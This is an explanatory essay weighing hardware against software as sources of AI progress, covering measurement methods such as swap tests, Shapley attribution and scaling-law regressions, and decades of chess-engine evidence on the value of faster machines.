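# Does hardware improvement translate into AI performance gains? Evidence from chess, vision, text processing and computer science output

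## The question and how hardware and software gains are told apart

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes broadly from faster, cheaper computers and from better methods for using them. There are good records of how much computing a dollar has bought in each decade. The effect of the extra computing on AI programs is much harder to measure, because new machines and new methods tend to arrive together, and because skill at chess, at recognising photographs and at translating sentences has no common unit.

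At a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Anders Sandberg of Oxford argued that faster hardware had improved AI only weakly in many domains. They said that better software had often produced larger gains. Researchers have since measured many of the same domains far more closely.

### The hardware argument and the reply to it

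The talk was a reply to what its speakers called the hardware argument. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attributed versions of it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge. The argument is that continued exponential improvement in hardware will make it inexpensive, within several decades, to exceed the human brain's processing power, and that programmers will then probably produce software with broadly human-level abilities within two more decades. Its conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

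Sandberg described the talk a day later in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He granted that the hardware forecast was plausible but focused on the step from hardware to software, since having a very fast computer does not mean knowing how to build a mind on it. Much of the talk reviewed how far hardware improvements had raised AI performance. He judged the link "pretty weak, but not non-existent". Faster hardware had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision, the automatic evolution of new algorithms and the use of larger datasets, but software often seemed to produce bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

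Sandberg's explanation was that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that must be done in order and that adding people does not shorten. The inventions AI needs are rare, and researchers have to design and run one experiment before they know what to try next. He suggested that ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot beat a thousand people working for ten. If he was right, faster chips shorten only the time researchers spend waiting for a computer.

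The answer mattered to Shulman and Sandberg because it affects how suddenly human-level AI would arrive. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level program will appear at about the time someone can just afford a machine big enough to run it. It will need something like the largest computer in the world, leaving little capacity for more copies, and it can spread no faster than the supply of chips allows. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough, so there will be a large surplus of computing power when the program is written. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years and the program arrives twenty years after the hardware was ready, the money that would once have run one copy will run about a thousand.

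That surplus is called hardware overhang, a situation in which existing computers could already run a far more capable program than anyone has written. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from a group that studies AI forecasting, describes the likely result as many powerful systems almost as soon as there is one. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes a new algorithm that exploits existing machines far more efficiently than its predecessors. On that reading, an overhang can arise whenever the programs in use are far from the best possible.

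Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and sharp one. He worried more about a late and sharp transition because societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AI docile, and whoever was ahead would have reasons to compromise on safety.

This reasoning is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the computer that produces the program is no bigger than the one that runs it. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) had already described a different arrangement, in which factory machines, perhaps with a thousand times the power of a robot's own processor, would do the learning once and then copy the result into every robot. A developer with such a machine could run many copies on the day training ended, even if hardware had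 been the limit all along.

### Two essays that give hardware the leading part

Moravec's main thesis was that AI performance improves as fast as AI researchers get access to faster hardware. His best evidence came from thirty years of robot vision, in which he matched what programs could do to computer speed, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS it could track a complicated grey patch, as smart bombs did, and at 100 MIPS it could keep a vehicle on a moderately unpredictable road. Programs for reading printed text improved in a similar way. Around 10 MIPS they relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

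AI made little visible progress between 1960 and 1990, even though computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful. Moravec's explanation was that AI programs never received that power. The field began on machines that cost as much as supercomputers and delivered a good fraction of 1 MIPS. As budgets shrank and research groups multiplied, laboratories used improvements in chips to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. They moved from a $100,000 Vax in the early 1980s to a $10,000 Sun workstation by the middle of the decade and a $1,000 personal computer in 1990, all at roughly 1 MIPS. The power available to a typical AI program began to rise only after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Chess was the main exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity.

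If Moravec's history is right, it partly weakens the 2010 argument. The typical AI program would have run on about the same amount of computing for half of the forty years after 1970, so the billionfold rise in hardware capacity is a poor measure of the computing available to AI.

In the peer comments on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that progress had tracked machine speed in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed was the constraint there. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to need more knowledge, and Hanson argued that Moravec's evidence didn't show that faster machines would help with those. Moravec replied that most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous processing power as well as enormous knowledge. But he conceded that if somebody gave a few researchers vast computers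 overnight, other bottlenecks would become important. In his example, a funder dismisses all but ten of a thousand researchers and spends the savings on supercomputers. The necessary hardware arrives in year 14 instead of year 20, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to use it, a limit similar to Sandberg's serial bottleneck.

Two decades later, Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, drew a related conclusion from seventy years of AI research. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if the available computing were constant, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem, which helps at first, but progress then plateaus. Sutton's examples are the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive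 search, the same pattern in Go some twenty years later, the success of statistical methods over those based on linguistic knowledge in speech recognition from the 1970s on, and the replacement of hand-designed visual features by neural networks.

The two methods that Sutton singles out, search and learning, are software, so his essay is not a case for hardware alone. He argues that the software worth having is the kind that keeps improving as machines grow, and Sandberg could have accepted that. The essay gives no figures for how much of any improvement came from machines, and Sutton already knew which methods had won in its four histories.

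### Better chips and bigger budgets

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a program. It grows through better chips, more chips and longer runs. Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Strictly speaking, only a rise in price-performance is hardware improvement.

Hardware price-performance and the compute programs use can grow at very different rates. In the decades Moravec describes, price-performance rose sharply, but spending per program fell so far that compute stood still. In recent AI, spending has instead added to the growth in compute. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and much of that comes from spending. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the yearly factors at 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for larger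 investment. By these figures, better chips account for about three tenths of the growth in compute, measured in logarithms, which turn multiplied factors into sums. A finding that compute drove most of an improvement therefore doesn't show how much came from better chips and how much from larger investment.

### Better methods in units of compute

Software progress means any improvement that gives more performance from the same compute, whether through better algorithms, data or code. Researchers convert it into compute so they can compare it with hardware progress. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would give the same improvement as techniques applied to a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They express this as the compute-equivalent gain,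 the factor by which an older method's compute must be multiplied for it to match a newer method. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some error rate and the new one needs 100, the gain is 3.

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by this gain. A laboratory that doubles its compute and adopts a method with a gain of 3 has six times the effective compute it had before.

That multiplication is valid only if the gain is the same for small and large runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, compares two hypothetical methods. One doubles efficiency at both 10^15 and 10^25 operations, while the other doubles it at 10^15 and increases it a thousandfold at 10^25. The second is a scale-dependent improvement, a software advance whose compute-equivalent gain grows with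 the compute available.

To allow for this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. A short derivation shows how such a function can arise. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size or training data. Suppose the old method's error is a·C^(−α) and the new method's is b·C^(−β), with β larger than α, so that the new method's error falls faster. Setting the new error at C/f equal to the old error at C and solving for f gives

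f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If α is four fifths of β, the gain grows as the fifth root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute roughly quadruples it without any new invention. A researcher who measured software progress before and after the increase would record a fourfold advance that came entirely from buying more compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents an extreme version. In that version, capability rises in proportion to algorithm quality only while training compute, T, exceeds that quality. If T is fixed, capability stops rising at T squared, however good the algorithms become.

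### Swap tests and the problem of order

The most direct way to separate machines from methods is to mix generations. A swap test runs a new program on an old machine, or an old program on a new machine. Suppose it produces these scores out of 100, which are invented:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 40 | 50 |
| **New program** | 60 | 90 |

The total gain is 50 points. Upgrading the machine first raises performance from 40 to 50, so hardware accounts for 10 points and software for the other 40. Upgrading the program first adds 20 points, and the new machine then adds 30. Hardware's share of the same total gain is therefore a fifth or three fifths, depending on which upgrade comes first.

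Shapley attribution, a technique from cooperative game theory, averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Hardware gets the average of 10 and 30, which is 20, and software the average of 40 and 20, which is 30. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, use it for three causes (compute, data and algorithms), which can be added in six orders. They note that it is the only rule that satisfies a set of natural conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole and that causes with the same effect receive equal shares.

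Shapley attribution is fair, but it hides how much of the gain depends on having both the new machine and the new program. In the example, the new machine alone adds 10 points and the new program alone adds 20. The other 20 points appear only when the two are used together, and the rule splits them equally by convention. Speaking of separate contributions is justified when this joint gain is small. A large joint gain means that the new program was written to use the new machine's strengths, or at least could not perform at its best without that machine.

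Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a swap test in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, and their account of the preparations shows what can go wrong. SAT, the satisfiability problem, is the problem of determining whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. The test compared solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer with solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer.

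The choice of test problems biases such a comparison. One old collection was so easy that a modern solver finished nearly every problem in under a second, while some recent competition problems were too large to transfer to the old machine and run there. Fichte and colleagues compromised on 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. They also left out solvers that run on many processors in parallel, because the old hardware could not support them, and so excluded a form of software progress that depends on new hardware. Old programs were also hard to run on modern systems. One well-known solver would not start, and others had to be modified before they would compile. Several crashed or solved fewer problems when compiled as 64-bit programs, which their programmers had not planned for. An old program's weak result on a new machine may therefore be due as much to problems in adapting it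 as to the quality of its algorithms.

### Regressions on historical systems

Swap tests need working copies of old programs, and training a large modern model on old machines would be prohibitively expensive. A statistical alternative is to collect the performance, compute, data and date of published systems, and fit a formula that predicts performance from the other three. Researchers then credit better methods with any improvement over time that compute and data do not explain.

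Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the scaling law

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the model's error in predicting text, N its number of adjustable parameters, D the amount of training text and E a floor that no model can get below. They then let N and D grow on paper with the calendar. A model of size N from year Y counts as one of size N·e^(n(Y−Y₀)), where Y₀ is a reference year and n is a rate that the data must supply. A second rate, d, does the same for the training text. Training compute is roughly six times N times D, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate n + d. If that sum comes to 0.7 a year, the compute needed for a given error halves about every twelve months.

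Economists measure productivity in the same way, as the part of output growth that labour and capital don't explain, and their method has the same weakness, because the residual includes everything missing from the formula. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell better training data from better use of the same data. A more serious problem is that compute and methods improved together over the period, so it is hard to estimate from the figures what either would have done alone. Their main formula also gives every laboratory in a given year the same quality of software, which is false. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, discussed this in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. He cited a critic's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate,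 and called the point potentially devastating.

Software gains that depend on scale also distort the estimate, because the formula assumes the same steady yearly rate of improvement for every size of model. If a single invention becomes more valuable as budgets rise, the regression result will look as if new ideas had arrived steadily.

### Controlled retraining

Researchers can avoid many of these confusions by rebuilding the old and new methods themselves, training both on the same data at several sizes, and recording how much compute each needs to reach the same error. They can also remove components from a modern system one at a time (ablation) to measure how much each contributes.

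This method is the cleanest, but it is also the most confined to small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained language models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. To draw conclusions about large systems, they had to extrapolate their fitted curves across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and over that range a slight error in a curve's slope becomes a large error in the result.

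Differences in tuning can also distort comparisons. A fair comparison needs the best settings for both methods, but researchers have usually spent years finding them for the currently popular one. Gundlach and colleagues mention an older optimisation procedure that the field long thought inferior for training Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. Later work with better settings found only a very small gap. One also cannot simply multiply the gains from separate components to get their combined effect. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the components together produced a 7.9-fold improvement.

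The measured rate of software progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that share one improved design, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured software progress is about 63% a year if the reference is the LSTM, an older kind of network for handling sequences. The series has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer, so using that as the reference gives no progress.

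### How the scale of performance changes the answer

All of these methods need a measure of performance, and the choice of measure alone can determine whether the returns to hardware look weak. The best-known measure is the Elo rating in chess, a scale of playing strength on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player who leads by d points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

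Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each doubling of compute adds 100 points to a chess program's rating. The program starts out level with an opponent that never changes. The last column gives the program's strength on the Bradley–Terry scale, where each player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths.

| Doublings of compute | Elo lead | Expected score | Strength relative to opponent |
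|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 8 | 800 | 99% | 100 |

The same games show different returns to hardware depending on how performance is measured. After the fourth doubling of hardware, further doublings add almost nothing to the expected score. On the Elo scale, every doubling adds the same amount, and in relative strength, each adds more than the one before.

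*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two developers whose compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. It proves that the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing on any bounded metric, meaning one with a ceiling, such as accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. On an unbounded metric, the gap persists unless the metric rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Elo can keep rising with the logarithm of compute, although perfect play or frequent draws may limit it in a particular game. The paper gives the example of a cheap smartphone that can now beat any world champion. Further improvement in chess engines is worthless to someone who only wants to beat humans, but still useful to someone who wants to beat other engines.

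Accuracy can hide steady progress in the same way. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one widely used scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A model that is right 90% of the time would need that increase to reach 95%, and the same increase again to reach 97.5%. The accuracy gain falls from 5 percentage points to 2.5, although the error rate halves both times. Whether the later halving matters depends on the use. If a single mistake ruins a long task, a program that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row, while one that fails on 0.5% has an even chance of completing about 138.

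The 2010 comparison between a billionfold rise in hardware and a much smaller rise in intelligence has this problem. A billionfold increase is thirty doublings, so it produces thirty equal steps on a scale that follows the logarithm of compute. Those steps may look like a small gain or like the distance from a beginner to a champion. The choice of scale also changes how much credit hardware gets. In the swap test, hardware's share ranged from 20% to 60% depending on the order, with gains counted in points. If the invented scores are percentages of correct answers and gains are counted as proportional cuts in error, the range becomes about 10% to 77%.

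Compute-equivalent gain doesn't depend on the units used to measure performance, because it is based only on when two programs perform equally well, and they do so on every scale that ranks programs in the same order. It does depend on the performance level chosen for the comparison. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that extra compute soon brings early programs up to an easy target, which makes better methods look unimportant, while an early program might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard one, which makes methods appear to account for all the progress. In image recognition, they found that the choice of target could change the estimated pace of software progress by about a factor of ten.

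## Chess programs that search: faster machines against better programs

Chess has one of the longest records for testing the 2010 claim. Programs have played it under the same rules since the 1950s, and Elo ratings allow comparisons between decades. The contribution of faster hardware is still disputed. In comparisons of old and new chess programs, or engines, hardware accounts for anywhere from under a quarter to about two thirds of the progress. Much of that spread comes from how engines turn speed into playing strength.

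### How an engine searches

A classical engine searches a tree of possible moves. The root is the position on the board, each legal move is a branch, and each reply branches again. Programmers call one move by one player a ply. At the last ply, the engine scores each position with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up such things as the pieces left on each side and how freely they can move. It then works back towards the root on a principle stated in *Computer Chess Programming Theory*, a guide for engine programmers: "The worse your opponent's best reply is, the better your move." Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, still searches such a tree but now also uses a small neural network, according to *706.stockfish_r*, SPEC's description of a processor benchmark based on the program.

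Searching deeper makes up for a crude evaluation. A formula that counts pieces will score winning a pawn as a gain even if the opponent can take a queen two plies later, but searching two plies further reveals the loss. The extra depth requires much more computation. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn, in which four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six plies to a million.

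In general, if each ply multiplies the number of positions by b, a search of d plies covers b^d of them. A machine that can examine N positions therefore reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b.

If every extra ply also adds about the same number of rating points, the rating rises with the logarithm of N. Each doubling of speed then adds the same number of points, so steady Elo gains require exponential growth in compute.

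The assumption that each extra ply adds the same number of rating points is only roughly true. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories made his chess machine Belle play against copies of itself that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of about 240 Elo. The four-ply version scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version, a gap of about 170. Twenty games are too few to show that the two gaps differ, but in a larger series Thompson found that the gain per ply shrank above a rating of about 2000.

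Better software lowers b in the formula. Suppose an engine has found a move that keeps the game level, then examines a second move and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins a rook. It can skip the opponent's other replies, because the second move is already worse than the first. This technique, alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as a full search. *Hardware vs Software*, a TalkChess forum discussion, gives the effective value of b as 40 without pruning and 6 with alpha-beta. Later engines also dropped moves that merely looked unpromising, which reduced b to 4 in the early 1990s and then to 2.

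At 20 plies, reducing the branching factor b from 4 to 2 shrinks the tree by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Another participant objected that programs that prune more play worse at the same depth, since they sometimes discard a good move. The smaller tree therefore improves play less than a computer a million times faster would. On a slow machine that searches only four plies, the same change shrinks the tree just sixteenfold, so better pruning helps more on faster machines. It also makes new hardware more useful, because doubling the speed adds half a ply when b is 4 and a whole ply when b is 2.

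### Sixty years of programs on one line

The most famous product of this approach is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, and it examined 200 million positions per second. When planning the hardware needed to beat Kasparov, the Deep Blue team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points, or about 60 points per doubling.

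Thompson and colleagues compared that rule with the historical record. They collected 31 programs, from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program on an IBM mainframe to Komodo 13.1, which played in the 2019 world computer championship. The ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and the later ones from games between computers. Compute grew by a factor of about 10^8 over the period. A straight line fitted to the ratings against the logarithm of compute rises by 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 16. Differences in compute account for 88% of the variation in ratings. Thompson and colleagues attribute the other 12% to other causes, such as algorithmic improvement that doesn't depend on compute.

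The 88% can't be read as hardware's share of progress, because programmers were improving their engines while compute grew. By their figures, compute rose 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. If a tenfold increase alone adds h points and new ideas add s points a year, the line will have a slope of about h + 7s. A slope of 242 fits both an h of 200 with an s of 6 and an h of 102 with an s of 20, and the programs lie equally close to the line in both cases. Anything else that grew steadily between 1957 and 2019 would also have followed the ratings closely.

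Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading with engineers' experiments, which show that more compute improves performance. That is good evidence that h is above zero, but measuring h requires tests that hold the program fixed. They also mention a possible exception for chess after 1997. The computers that chess programs used have become cheaper since then, so programmers may have had less reason to prove that extra speed was worth its price.

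For her 2013 survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace took an estimate of the value of a hardware doubling from the literature and credited software with all the improvement that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, did not explain (Hernandez and Brown, 2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*). AI Impacts gives the result as about 50 points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware, and warns that the estimates are very noisy. The split depends almost entirely on the estimated value of a doubling. If hardware doubles every two years, it accounts for half of the progress when a doubling is worth 50 points and four fifths when a doubling is worth 80.

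Faster hardware and a better program both contributed to a jump in one chess rating list in 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list as very regular between 1984 and 2018, apart from this jump, which was worth about four years of normal progress. That year, the association moved some programs from a 1,200 MHz machine with 256 MB of memory to a 2.4 GHz machine with 2 GB, and a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took over first place. Two other lists, which had not changed their hardware, also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less. The average program on the Swedish list gained about that much at the time. The new machine probably accounts for those 120 points and the new engine for the rest.

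### Old engines against new ones

Hyatt (2010), in *Final results*, compared the 1995 and 2010 versions of his engine, Crafty. Both ran on the same hardware against the same opponents, with the same starting positions and time limits, in runs of 30,000 games. The newer version was about 360 points stronger, with an error of a few points.

VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, summarises Hyatt's estimate of the gain from faster hardware. Hardware had become about a thousand times faster, which is ten doublings, and Hyatt's tests suggested about 80 points per doubling. That implies 800 points from hardware, about two thirds of the total. Hyatt doubted that the Crafty of 1995 was 1,100 points weaker than its successor on a modern machine, but he expected the ratio to hold.

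The 360-point gain from software comes from direct play and has a very small error, while the 800-point gain from hardware is an extrapolation that assumes the tenth doubling of speed adds as much as the first. If their sum is too large, the hardware figure is most likely the one that is too high, which would make hardware's share smaller. The choice of engine also matters. Crafty was no longer the best program in 2010, when Rybka 4 was more than 300 points stronger. Adding 300 points to the software gain raises it to 660, compared with 600 for hardware at the more usual 60 points per doubling. A consistent comparison would also replace the old Crafty with the best engine of 1995.

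Two strong chess players, one of them a grandmaster, maintained in a conversation that engines had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had become faster. This prompted a much-quoted match, reported by Silver (2014) in *Komodo 8*, in which the older engine had the faster machine. Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, ran on a quad-core desktop computer, and the new Komodo 8 ran on a 2013 smartphone. Komodo took about 50 times as long on the phone as on the desktop to search the opening position to 20 plies. The engines played three starting positions twice each, with colours reversed, at fifteen minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. Komodo won 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

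Silver played only six games, a very small sample, because he had to enter every move by hand. The score implies a lead of 280 points, but if two of the wins had been draws, it would have implied only 120. Silver also worked for ChessBase, which sells Komodo, and the article ends by recommending that readers buy the program.

A better objection from readers was that an engine from 2006 might not use a 2014 processor efficiently. The factor of 50 applies to Komodo, so Deep Shredder's real advantage may have been smaller. One reader thought that phones were only 8 to 10 times slower than desktops on general tests, while another had timed chess searches on a similar pair of devices and found the desktop 41 times faster. Even a tenfold handicap would be enough to refute the claim that engines had not improved. However, the match does not measure hardware's contribution, because neither engine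 played on both machines.

A Stockfish developer's later estimate, relayed in the forum thread *Software vs hardware* (2022), covers both hardware and software. The developer estimated that Stockfish from 2010, on a top processor of that year, would have to run about 4,000 times as long as the 2022 version on 2022 hardware to produce analysis of similar strength. Software contributed a factor of 400 and hardware a factor of 10. These equal 8.6 and 3.3 doublings, so hardware accounts for about 28% of the total doublings. The software factor includes the neural evaluation that Stockfish adopted in 2020.

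### A champion's strength on a desktop of the 1990s

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) looked for the slowest machine on which a modern engine could play at Kasparov's level. Stockfish 8 played 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older engines. Hippke varied the number of positions it could search, kept the memory constant, and matched the resulting speeds to processors of past years. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 MIPS, and the 486-DX4, a desktop processor released in 1994, delivers about 70. On this estimate, an ordinary computer could have run a program of world-champion strength three years before Deep Blue's victory.

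The date when a personal computer could have run Stockfish at Kasparov's level is somewhat uncertain. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) moved it from 1994 to 1997 by replacing MIPS with direct measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish searches on old processors. The engines actually available on personal computers reached that level in about 2006, so the gap shrank from some fifteen years to about ten. The new measurements would also support an earlier date, because they imply that Stockfish needs a little over 80,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could search that many in about thirteen seconds.

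Memory has the opposite effect. Stockfish normally stores 128 MB of positions it has already examined, and machines of the 486 era could hold that much but seldom had the memory installed. Hippke's scale also treats ratings from games between engines as equivalent to Kasparov's rating from games against people. The mid-1990s is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by several years.

With better software, a desktop computer could have matched Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue examined more than two thousand times as many positions in one second as Stockfish 8 would need for an entire move at the same level of play. The ratio is rough because programs count positions differently, but differences in counting cannot explain a gap this large. Chess in 1997 was a clear case of hardware overhang, which Hippke estimates at two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

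### What one more doubling is worth

The same experiments show how the value of speed changes for a single program. Hippke made Stockfish 8 play against a copy with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, twelve times in all. The loss per halving varies unevenly, with four successive halvings losing 108, 67, 53 and 175 points, so the table groups them in threes.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
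|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1903 to 2716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2716 to 3030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3030 to 3240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3240 to 3302 | 21 |

A doubling adds about thirteen times as many points at the top of the table as at the bottom. The familiar rules of 60, 70 or 80 points per doubling describe the middle of the range, where engines have usually operated. Some of the decline in gains may be specific to Stockfish 8. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, the gain stayed at or above 70 points per doubling until the engine was searching more than 4 million positions per move, whereas with Stockfish it fell below 70 at about 1 million.

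One program's returns shrink sharply, yet the historical line that Thompson and colleagues drew is straight. The most likely explanation is that their line passes from one program to the next. Each engine gains less as its machine gets faster, and then a better engine arrives that still gains a lot at that speed. If so, part of the steady return of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute came from better software, and compute would have added far fewer points if everyone had kept the software of 1957.

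### Five doublings against three

The most useful swap test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021), covers a shorter period. It compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Hippke chose two versions of the same engine after first trying Stockfish against Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, and a program that loses every game has no measurable rating.

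To measure hardware progress, Hippke chose a good processor costing under $1,000 in each year. The 2013 processor searched 10 million positions per second and the 2021 processor searched 78 million, so hardware speed increased about eight times at a roughly constant price. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to play as well as Stockfish 13.

In those eight years, software increased effective compute 32-fold, which is five doublings, and hardware increased it 8-fold, which is three. Hardware therefore accounts for three of the eight doublings, or about 38%.

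Hippke estimates compute's share at 30–50%, using a different calculation. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on a rating list that includes many engines, and 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, which match new versions against old ones and produce larger differences. Dividing 189 by each gap gives 50% and 30%.

But both gaps compare the two programs on equal machines, so they include only the software gain. The full progress from the old program on the old processor to the new program on the new one also includes the hardware gain of 189 points. Hardware's share of the total is therefore 33% with the 379-point gap, or 189 / (189 + 379), and 23% with the 631-point gap, or 189 / (189 + 631). The count in doublings is safer than either percentage because it doesn't depend on which rating list is right.

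Hippke ran only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and assumed the result would carry over to longer ones. Stockfish 13 has a neural evaluation, which its 2013 predecessor lacked, so not all of the five doublings come from better search.

On a rented modern server, Rebel 6 drew 18 of 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 and lost the rest, which puts it 941 rating points behind, give or take 63. From that result, Rebel's rating on the server works out to 2689, up from 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. The server, about 200 times faster, therefore added 274 points. The total gain from Rebel on the Pentium to Stockfish on the server was 1,215 points, so by this calculation hardware accounts for 23% of it.

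### Why the estimates disagree

| Comparison | Period | Hardware's share | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VandeWettering on Hyatt's Crafty test | 1995–2010 | about two thirds | Elo |
| AI Impacts | four decades | about half | Elo |
| Hippke, Stockfish 3 and 13 | 2013–2021 | 38% | doublings |
| *Software vs hardware* | 2010–2022 | 28% | doublings |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 1994–2020 | 23% | Elo |

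According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Adamczewski (2022) measured how much chess engines had improved at a fixed clock speed and found that hardware was roughly twice as important as software in the history of computer chess.

The results for Crafty and Rebel cover similar years but are nearly opposite, mainly because the two calculations use different values for a doubling. Hyatt's figure was 80 points. Rebel gained 274 points from between seven and eight doublings, or about 36 points each, perhaps because its programmers had not designed it to search so many positions. Rebel's two ratings also come from different lists, and an offset of 100 points between those lists would change the gain by more than a third.

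The order of the upgrades accounts for some of the rest. Rebel, the old program, gains 274 points from the new machine. In Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 gains about 430 points over almost the same range of speeds. If Stockfish 13 would gain about as much as Stockfish 8, measuring the hardware gain with the new program instead of the old one raises hardware's share from 23% to about 35%.

Time per move has a similar effect, because more time, like a faster processor, lets an engine search more positions per move. Giving an engine eight times as long per move shifts it down one row in the table of returns, and at the lower end the next doubling then adds 21 points instead of 70. Hardware therefore tends to look better in tests with very short games, and software in tests at tournament speed.

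The effect of memory is harder to judge. Hippke found that the size of the table of stored positions changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, while some engine enthusiasts think that modern programs depend heavily on it. Stored endgame solutions, which now fill 140 terabytes, add about 50 points.

These differences make a single percentage for chess hard to defend. The estimates in doublings put hardware's share of the improvement since 2010 between a quarter and two fifths. The evidence for earlier decades is weaker, and hardware's share may have been larger then because each doubling of speed added more playing strength on slower machines.

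### Software that needs a bigger machine

Some of the software progress measured in these tests would have been of little use on older computers. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would isolate the third part. To learn what a very large investment in software might achieve, he needed to know how much programmers can improve software when the hardware stays the same.

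He proposed two matches. The first runs the old engine on hardware from its own time and measures how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. The first figure measures improvement at the task the old engine was designed for, while the second also includes adaptation to modern hardware. If the new engine could win with a hundredth of the old compute, but the old engine needed 10,000 times the new compute, the remaining factor of 100 would come from adaptation.

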